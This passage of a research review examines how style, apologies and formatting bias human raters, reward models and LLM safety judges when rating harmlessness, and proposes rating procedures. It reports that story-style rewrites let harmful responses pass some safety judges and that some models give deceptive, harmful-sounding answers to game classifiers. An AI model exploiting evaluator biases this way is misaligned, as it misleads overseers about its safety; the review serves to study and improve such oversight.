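| Skywork-Reward, the highest scorer overall | 97% | 99% | 99% |
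| Trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 88% | 90% | 89% |
| Trained on Nectar, another preference dataset | 70% | 88% | 96% |
| Trained on votes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | 17% | 49% | 86% |

The Stack Exchange model did no better than chance when the styles matched, so it had apparently learned nothing about refusing harmful requests. It mostly followed style. People voting on technical answers have little reason to reward refusals, and longer answers to technical questions may often be better.

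Style had almost no effect on the model trained on Anthropic's data on these prompts. That fits the earlier finding that garbled or useless responses often counted as harmless in those data. It doesn't rule out a halo in subtler cases, because a response that explains how to rob a bank is easy to tell from a refusal. Style affected the same model much more on requests that only sounded dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the good response answered the question and the bad one refused. The model scored the good response higher 85% of the time when it was the more elaborate of the two, but only 44% of the time when it was plainer.

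Errors of fact were even harder to detect. When the bad response was more elaborate, Skywork-Reward scored the good one higher only 34% of the time in general conversation, 28% in mathematics and 31% in programming. An excessive dose in a well-written medical answer is more like these errors than like instructions for a bank robbery, so the high safety scores may give too favourable an impression.

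### Apologies, citations and friendly closings

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Hongyu Chen and Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant of the AI company Cohere tested 11 LLM judges on safety. They used 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts about child sexual abuse material, sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm.

The researchers altered the responses in ways they considered irrelevant to safety. One response consisted of tweets claiming that aircraft trails are secret chemical spraying. Three versions kept the tweets unchanged but added either an opening apology ("I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this"), citations to Wikipedia and an invented source, or a closing question about whether the user needed anything else. In a fourth version, a language model made the text wordier without changing its meaning.

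In the first test, each judge compared a response with an altered copy and could call a tie, which was the right answer. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the altered copy won minus the percentage that it lost. In the second, more realistic test, judges compared responses from two different models, and the researchers measured how many percentage points a model's win rate changed when they altered all its responses.

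Each cell gives the score from the first test, followed by the change in win rate from the second.

| Judge | Apology | Invented citation | Friendly closing | Wordier text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97, 15 | −10, −3 | −14, 0 | −25, −1 |
| GPT-4o | 83, 13 | −4, −7 | 0, 0 | −14, −1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76, 12 | −7, −5 | 2, 0 | −9, −1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67, 10 | −16, −5 | 10, 1 | −12, −1 |
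| Llama 3 70B | 66, 6 | −19, 0 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48, 12 | 2, −1 | −1, −1 | 1, 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46, 4 | −4, 0 | −17, −1 | −5, 0 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 40, 5 | −9, −5 | 2, 2 | −22, −2 |
| Mistral Large | 39, 1 | −3, −5 | 0, 0 | −5, −1 |
| Command R Plus | −2, 1 | −2, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Command R | −49, −8 | −48, −8 | −4, 0 | 8, −1 |

Apologies had by far the largest effect of the four. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy almost every time (98%, as rounded in the paper's abstract). In the second test, apologies mattered less because the responses also differed in content, but an unfair gain of 15 points could still change which model looked safer. Swapping the order of the two responses changed win rates by up to 29 points.

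These results are poor evidence of a competence halo. An apology suggests that a model is refusing, not that it is capable. The invented citation is the clearest competence cue of the four, and nearly all the judges marked it down or ignored it. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant can't explain why, but the judges may have been right, because a citation could make false claims about chemical spraying more believable and therefore more harmful. The judges are also models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

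A judge's agreement with people poorly predicted how much these changes would affect it. The judges agreed with trained annotators on 62% to 71% of pairs. Command R Plus had one of the two lowest rates, at 62%, but was the least affected by the four alterations. Panels of three to five judges did better overall, especially one that combined judges with opposite biases. Most judges favoured apologies, so, as expected with majority voting, even the best panel did too.

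Polish could influence these safety data even if annotators made no mistakes, as with the guidelines that reward convincing arguments. If two responses were equally safe, the instructions encouraged annotators to choose the better-quality one, though they could call a tie if the responses were very similar.

### Comparing judges with people on the same text

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing wording separately from content. The researchers took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each as a bulleted list, a formal news report and a story. Four safety judge models then labelled every version as safe or unsafe, and the researchers also collected new human labels for the rewritten responses.

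The human labels matched the originals in every case for the lists and stories, and in 99% of cases for the news reports. Some of the judges' verdicts did change. The table shows the share of harmful responses that each judge wrongly called safe.

| Safety judge | Original | Bulleted list | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
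| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The news report is the closest to a competence cue, and it substantially affected only the HarmBench judge. That judge's error rate on 50 harmful responses rose from 12% to 24%, a difference of six mistakes. Stories misled three of the four judges, perhaps because the story format made dangerous instructions look like fiction.

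The human result is some of the most direct evidence on harmlessness ratings, and it shows no halo. But the responses came from a set built to test attacks on chatbots, so the harm was probably obvious. Raters also had to choose between safe and unsafe, which could hide a small change that a seven-point scale would show. And the formal news style may not have made the responses seem much more expert.

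### Human ratings or patterns in safety data?

Human bias is one possible source of these habits in judges and reward models. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 language models for 30 human biases and found each bias in at least some models. They think models probably acquire such biases through human-written text and RLHF. But their tests concerned managers' decisions rather than safety, and finding the same bias in people and models doesn't show how the models acquired it.

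Patterns in safety data better explain the effect of apologies. Models often apologise when they refuse dangerous requests, so a judge can label many responses correctly by looking for an apology. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant conclude that judges often rely on such correlations rather than on an understanding of safety. Nobody has shown that people make the same mistake, and few would think an apology made the tweets about chemical spraying safe. The explanation is also incomplete, because offers of further help tend to follow refusals too, yet the friendly closing had little effect.

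AI judges' treatment of citations also suggests that they don't simply copy people. They tended to mark down invented sources, whereas Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with dead links, though the crowdworkers were rating helpfulness.

Judges can also be too harsh for superficial reasons. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes earlier findings that they respond more to malicious-sounding language than to knowledge that would help someone do harm. Some models exploit this weakness by giving deceptive answers that sound harmful, which safety classifiers count as real harm. Non-specialists make a similar mistake when they overrate a confident but useless recipe. The judges' error could come from safety data in which threatening words and real danger usually appear together.

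Human choices are a more plausible source for the effects of jargon and formatting. In the data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, when only one of two responses was formatted as a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. But raters may have chosen the lists because their content was better.

The right fix depends on where the bias comes from. If raters have a halo, more careful ratings would help. If a reward model has learned to treat a real correlation between fluency and harmlessness as if it always held, even unbiased ratings of the same responses might not fix the problem. The developer would need to add pairs that break the correlation, such as one in which a fluent answer with a dangerous dose is rated below a clumsy answer with the right dose.

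## Which rating procedures reduce the bias?

Developers can change who does the rating, what raters are asked, what raters see, or how the scores are processed. Nobody appears to have tested these changes on a competence halo in harmlessness ratings. The case for each one rests on other kinds of judgement, such as how fluent a text is, whether an answer is accurate, or how well someone did a job. Warning raters about the halo is a popular idea, but it has sometimes made ratings less accurate.

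### Separate tasks and separate raters

In decoupled annotation, raters judge harmlessness separately from helpfulness. For *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), more than 70 crowdworkers checked responses against 14 categories of harm, such as self-harm and drug abuse. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. The crowdworkers then ranked several responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

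Ranking responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness spares raters from trading one goal against the other. If a user asks how to make methamphetamine, a rater who can give only one overall ranking has to weigh a clear recipe's usefulness against its danger, and raters will weigh them differently. With two rankings, a rater can mark the recipe as both the most helpful response and the most harmful.

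*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used the same scheme and compared it with a single overall ranking. Crowdworkers agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% on the single ranking. Researchers checked a tenth of the work and approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but under 80% of the single ones. This gain may not hold in other datasets. In Ji and colleagues' larger dataset, agreement on the separate rankings was 62.4% for helpfulness and 60.9% for harmlessness, about the same as for the single ranking in *Safe RLHF*.

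Agreement between raters is also the wrong way to measure the halo effect, because raters who all prefer polished prose will agree more. Taking a majority vote likewise strengthens any bias the raters share.

Models trained on decoupled data seem safer. In *BeaverTails*, Ji and colleagues found that GPT-4 judged a model trained this way less harmful than the starting model 82.6% of the time, against 68.6% for a model trained on a single mixed ranking. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a later dataset, gave a similar result. But the mixed-ranking model in *BeaverTails* was also trained with a different method, so the decoupled ratings may explain only part of the difference.

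Even with decoupling, someone ranking two answers for harmlessness alone still reads the same assured sentences that signal competence. In both projects, the same person also ranked the responses for helpfulness, so one judgement could influence the other. Giving the two jobs to different people would prevent that, but two people would have to read every response, and the assured prose could still affect each of them. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers missed errors in assertive answers even though a separate group scored overall quality.

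*RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) also hid the distracting information from some raters. Crowdworkers rated short texts that three computer systems had written from structured data. They rated each text's naturalness (whether a native speaker could have written it), informativeness (whether it included all the useful data) and overall quality. Some rated all three in one task, and others rated them in separate tasks. In the separate tasks, people rating naturalness didn't see the data, so they couldn't tell whether the text had left anything out.

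The table gives the correlations between ratings, first for the combined task and then for the separate tasks. In magnitude estimation, people score each text relative to a reference text. RankME adds a side-by-side comparison of the systems' texts.

| Rating scale | Naturalness and quality | Informativeness and quality |
|---|---|---|
| Six-point scale | .54, −.01 | .00, .54 |
| Magnitude estimation | .44, −.03 | .48, .71 |
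| RankME | .28, −.04 | .55, .74 |

Separating the tasks removed the correlation between naturalness and quality but strengthened the one between informativeness and quality. Novikova and colleagues think this is because raters still saw the data when scoring informativeness and quality. If so, hiding the data reduced the correlations more than splitting the tasks did. Inconsistent scoring might explain some of the near-zero correlations, but probably not all of them, since the correlation between naturalness and quality also disappeared on the RankME scale, where raters were most consistent.

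It is less clear that the raters became more accurate. They were supposed to consider fluency when judging quality, so a correlation of zero may be too low. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) reports that the organisers of a text-generation contest still thought the method good enough to use on 21 systems.

To reduce a competence halo in harmlessness ratings, a developer would need to hide a response's prose from the people judging its content. Novikova and colleagues did the reverse, hiding the content from the people judging the prose.

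### Specific questions in place of a general impression

A general question such as "Which response is less harmful?" can lead raters to judge by their overall impression. For Sparrow, a chatbot described in 2022, DeepMind wrote a list of rules, such as not making threats, and asked raters about each one separately. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, split the desired behaviour into small statements about a response, such as whether a refusal is judgmental, and had a language model check them. This removes any halo effect from human raters in this part of the rating, but introduces the tendencies of LLM judges.

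Specific questions seem to produce more consistent answers. In *BeaverTails*, crowdworkers agreed on the safe-or-unsafe label 81.7% of the time, and on which of two responses was more harmless about 61% of the time. Chance alone would give about 51% and 50%, so agreement corrected for chance was about .63 for the label and .22 for the ranking. Ranking is harder partly because some pairs are equally safe or equally dangerous, so a developer could collect the label and let raters call a tie when ranking.

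A precise question doesn't help a rater who can't find out the answer. Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers specific yes-or-no questions. Agreement was .94 on whether a response refused the request, which anyone can see, but .64 on whether it contained a factual error, which takes checking.

Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, recommend splitting an answer into single facts and checking each one. They argue that people mistake fluency for truth because of a halo effect, and that rating correctness on a 1-to-5 scale encourages this mistake. Nine of the 19 medical papers they sampled used such scales to judge whether AI answers were correct or complete. This is a position paper with no experiment of its own, but the reasoning is sound, because a single fact such as "Starts at 500 mg twice daily" has much less polish to sway a rater than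 a well-organised page about blood pressure.

Rules take work to write, and raters may ignore a harm that no rule mentions. Elangovan and colleagues suggest having experts apply draft guidelines independently and revising the guidelines if the experts disagree. Rules can also reward polish, as the scale that asks for convincing arguments does, and agreement among raters won't reveal this problem. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) likewise reserves the top two harmlessness scores for responses whose analysis is "thorough, well-structured, and thoughtfully reasoned".

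A list of broken rules is also a poor measure of severity. Ji and colleagues trained one model against 14 separate harm classifiers, an approach they compare to Sparrow's. GPT-4 judged it less harmful than the starting model in 59% to 65% of comparisons, depending on how they combined the classifiers, compared with 82.6% for the model trained with harmlessness rankings. They point out that a response in several harm categories isn't necessarily worse than a response in one. Rankings are therefore still useful for responses that differ clearly in how much harm they could do.

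### Training raters

Psychologists have tried for decades to train people who rate job performance to avoid halo. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) pooled the results for four kinds of training, counting halo and accuracy as separate outcomes. The two most relevant here are rater error training and frame-of-reference training. Rater error training describes common mistakes, including halo, and tells people to avoid them. Frame-of-reference training teaches a shared standard, using examples of good, average and poor performance.

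Error training tends to reduce halo without making ratings more accurate. Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, tested this with videotapes of actors following scripts that showed set levels of performance. Training reduced the correlations among students' ratings but did not bring the ratings closer to the scripted levels. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, found the same with 108 people. Adding error training to accuracy training made ratings less accurate than accuracy training alone. Bernardin and Pence had also reported a loss of accuracy in 1980.

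This is probably because people learn a new habit instead of better judgement. When they are told that halo makes scores too similar, they spread their scores out, which removes true halo along with illusory halo. A harmlessness rater warned about good writing might do something similar. For example, the rater might suspect a trick in a polished answer that gives the right dose, and score it 4 out of 7 when it deserves a 6. That error is larger than most halos would cause.

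Frame-of-reference training has a better record. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the earlier review with over four times as many studies and confirmed that this training improves accuracy. Practice seems to be an important part of it. *Rater training* separated the parts of the training in an experiment and found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and that feedback on them improved it further.

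Frame-of-reference training doesn't always work. Maniar, in *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, randomly assigned 47 surgeons to receive this training or none before they assessed trainees' suturing and knot-tying. Reliability and validity improved with training, but not significantly. The trial may have been too small to detect an effect, or surgeons may already share a standard for these skills.

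For AI responses, trainees could score a few dozen answers that experts have already scored, and see the expert score and the reason for it after each one. The set should include dangerous answers in clumsy prose and safe ones in good prose. Otherwise trainees could do well by distrusting everything that reads smoothly. The main drawbacks are that the training takes experts' time and needs new examples for each subject, since practice with answers about drug doses teaches little about electrical wiring.

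### Changing what raters see

A developer could have a language model rewrite every response in the same neutral style before anyone rates it. The score would still apply to the original response, but raters would never see its headings, jargon or confident opening. No study seems to have tested this as a remedy. The closest evidence is from Eiras and colleagues, who found that human safety labels hardly changed when a model rewrote responses as lists, news reports or stories. This suggests that raters can still recognise obvious harms after rewriting, but a halo matters least for those harms.

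The rewriting model might also drop a warning, correct a wrong dose without being asked, or turn "probably harmless" into "harmless". Someone would have to check a sample of rewrites against the originals for changes to numbers, warnings and hedges. Even an accurate rewrite hides harm that comes from tone, such as false certainty about a lump. To catch this, raters could score the neutral version first and then see the original, changing the score only if they can say how the wording makes the advice more or less dangerous.

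Researchers can plant test items to learn how raters handle ordinary responses without changing those responses. Hosking and colleagues planted off-topic items and found that raters were paying attention, but these items can't show a halo because an off-topic answer is easy to recognise in any style.

A better set would use the crossed design, so the developer could calculate hit and false-alarm rates separately for each style. With 25 polished harmful items, a rater who catches 80% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, which is too imprecise to judge individual raters. Pooling forty such raters reduces the margin to about 2.5 points, provided the items are varied enough that one odd example doesn't distort the result. The items have to look ordinary, and the developer has to replace them as raters begin to recognise them.

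### Showing confidence and sources

Raters might catch more errors if they could see where an answer came from or the model's confidence in it. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested such factuality indicators on 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong, about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg, and still ended by advising the user to consult a healthcare professional.

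Some answers came with no indicator. Others had icons for sources, a high- or low-confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence such as "Plant experts agree". Before learning whether an answer was right, people rated how accurate it seemed on a scale from 1 to 5.

Participants were poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Those who saw some indication of confidence gave correct answers an average rating of 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. A high-confidence label, which the researchers assigned regardless of accuracy, raised the average rating by the same amount, from 3.62 to 3.77, and did so about equally for correct and incorrect answers. In signal detection terms, the label made participants more lenient but no better at distinguishing the two.

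Confidence labels would do better if they showed high confidence on correct answers and low confidence on incorrect ones. If the two effects simply add up, such labels would double the gap to about 0.3 points, which is still small on a five-point scale. The model's confidence would also have to track its accuracy, because otherwise the label gives raters one more cue of competence.

People disagree about what confidence means, which is part of the difficulty. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users. Some took confidence as the chance that the answer was right, and others as a sign of agreement with a source. One thought it meant the AI had already double-checked, which would make her less likely to check for herself.

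Source icons produced no significant difference in perceived accuracy from any other condition. Interviewees wanted sources but said they might not open them when in a hurry, and they preferred to see the exact passage that supported a claim. A developer could show raters a passage from an official drug reference beside each dose. This differs from showing the model's own citations, which may be invented and are part of what the rater is judging. Warren and colleagues measured perceived accuracy and trust among ordinary users, so their study doesn't show whether any of these indicators would help someone rate harmlessness.

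### Experts and AI assistance

An expert who knows the right dose has less need to guess from the prose whether a response is safe. Hosking and colleagues recommend training a knowledgeable group of annotators and giving them precise instructions and plenty of examples, though they expect this to solve only part of the problem. Experts are expensive and still disagree, as the clinicians in Nigeria did about safety. Nobody has measured whether experts have a smaller competence halo than other raters when both judge the same responses for harm.

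AI assistance is cheaper, and an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues made it look promising. People who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026, AAAI) reanalysed those conversations. On the test of factual knowledge, people who got a question right exchanged fewer messages with the model than people who got it wrong (4.5 versus 5.6), and those who sent no messages did best. The improvement didn't seem to come from questioning the model for longer.

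Recchia and colleagues suggest that people often answered a question themselves when they knew the answer and accepted the model's answer when they didn't. The evidence is indirect, since hard questions probably cause both longer conversations and more mistakes, whatever strategy people use. The pattern was also absent from a reading task in which people didn't have time to read the whole story, but there they would rarely have known the answer.

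The strategy can score higher than both the person and the model with little oversight. Suppose there are 100 questions with two options each. A person knows 40 of the answers and would guess the rest, scoring about 70 alone. The model gets 75 right, with its errors spread evenly. The person overrules the model on the questions they know, which corrects 10 of its 25 errors and brings their combined score to 85. If a better model gets 95 right, and its five errors all fall among the questions the person can't answer, their combined score is 95, but the person corrects nothing.

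As models improve, ratings could look more accurate while raters catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. A competence halo would make this worse, because raters might defer to the model even on questions where they know enough to object. Developers can check whether raters are providing oversight by counting the model errors they catch and comparing the raters' accuracy with that of someone who accepts every answer.

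Recchia and colleagues made that comparison in two experiments. In the first, GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time, while people who could question it were right 69% of the time. Showing them AI-written arguments for both options raised their accuracy to 73%, no better than the model's.

The second experiment gave people far more time. In it, 106 freelancers in the UK answered 48 questions about surgery, two areas of law and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. Participants were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without. They would have done slightly better by accepting every GPT-4 answer, which would also have saved each person 16 hours of research.

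Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose on average after they researched it, even when the answer was wrong, though less than when it was right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. The suggestions did little good partly because many were poor; experts thought only 39% of them would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The participants had also read that the AI was usually right, so it was reasonable for someone who couldn't understand the law to defer to it.

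These experiments measured accuracy, and all the participants saw GPT-4's ordinary prose, so the results can't show how much of the deference came from polish. They do suggest having raters look up facts such as the dose before reading the response, so that they have no answer to confirm while they search. Recchia and colleagues asked for people's first guesses before showing the AI's answer, but participants did all their research afterwards, so this change is untested.

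### Correcting the data afterwards

Developers can also leave the ratings alone and try to remove the effect of style during training. A style control adds a term to the usual formula for the reward model:

P(A beats B) = σ(R(A) − R(B) + γΔs)

Δs is how much more of a style feature, such as length, formatting or jargon, response A has than response B, and γ is the weight that training gives to that difference. The developer includes the γ term when fitting the raters' choices and drops it when scoring new responses. Ideally, γ captures the raters' preference for style, and *R* reflects only the content. This is the cheapest remedy because it needs no new ratings.

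The γ term can also include real differences in safety. Suppose polished responses really are safer on average, by an amount worth 0.6 in this formula, and the raters' halo adds 0.4. If the reward model can't detect what makes those responses safer, such as correct doses, it will attribute the whole 1.0 to style. Dropping the γ term then removes the 0.6 of real safety along with the 0.4 of halo. Training a model on the corrected scores would favour responses with correct doses less strongly. Psychologists raised the same objection to adjusting job ratings for a rater's overall impression.

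Unlike ordinary comparisons, planted pairs can separate the halo from real differences in safety. Suppose raters choose the polished version 56% of the time when both versions give identical advice and experts consider them equally safe. That is a halo of 0.24 in the formula. The developer can fix γΔs at 0.24 for similar pairs instead of letting training estimate it, so that real differences in safety stay in *R*.

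This correction assumes that the halo is about the same size for every subject. The halo may be larger for drug doses than for insults, so each subject needs its own planted pairs. The correction also adjusts only for a general preference for polished answers, not for a rater's failure to notice an overdose. Correcting for that failure would take extra pairs in which the plain answer is safe and the polished one is harmful, and someone would still have to know which is which.

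### A protocol for one medical answer

Suppose a developer wants a harmlessness rating for the wrong labetalol answer from Warren and colleagues' experiment. The answer is short, orderly and sensible in tone, but its starting dose is five times too high. The steps below combine the better-supported procedures, but nobody has tested the combination.

1. **Train the rater.** A pharmacist practises on about 30 medical answers with agreed expert scores and gets feedback after each. The set contains equal numbers of polished and plain answers, both safe and dangerous. The instructions explain what makes an answer dangerous and don't warn against good writing.

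2. **Look up the facts first.** The pharmacist sees only the user's question and finds the recommended dose in an official drug reference. They write down a starting dose of 100 mg twice daily, the usual maintenance dose and the maximum.

3. **Check the claims without the prose.** A language model lists the answer's claims, and another person makes sure that the list matches the original. The pharmacist marks each claim as right, wrong or impossible to tell. The starting dose of 500 mg is wrong, and so are the maintenance dose and the maximum of up to 7,400 mg a day. The advice to consult a professional is fine.

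4. **Judge the harm.** The pharmacist answers specific questions about whether following the advice could injure a typical patient, whether it could injure a vulnerable one, and how badly. On a scale from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (completely harmless), they give this answer a 1. The closing advice to see a professional might prevent some injuries, but it doesn't make the dose safe.

5. **Read the original.** The pharmacist now sees the full response and may change the score only by naming a phrase and saying how it would affect what a patient does. "Typically starts at" makes the dose sound routine, which is a reason to keep the score low. "Clear and professional" isn't an acceptable reason to raise it.

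6. **Rate helpfulness separately.** A different person does this without seeing the harmlessness score. If the developer needs a comparison with another response, the harmlessness scores decide it, and equal scores count as a tie.

7. **Keep testing.** About one answer in 20 is a planted item from the crossed design. If pharmacists miss more overdoses in polished answers than in plain ones, they get more practice with feedback. If they are only slightly too generous to polish across the board, the developer subtracts the measured amount.

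Steps 2 to 5 might take a pharmacist six minutes. At an assumed $60 an hour, that adds $6 per answer, not counting the second person or the planted items. Few developers would pay that for every response, and some requests, such as one for a cake recipe, don't need it. Developers could start with cheaper raters and planted items on every subject, then send pharmacists the kinds of question on which those raters most often miss the danger.
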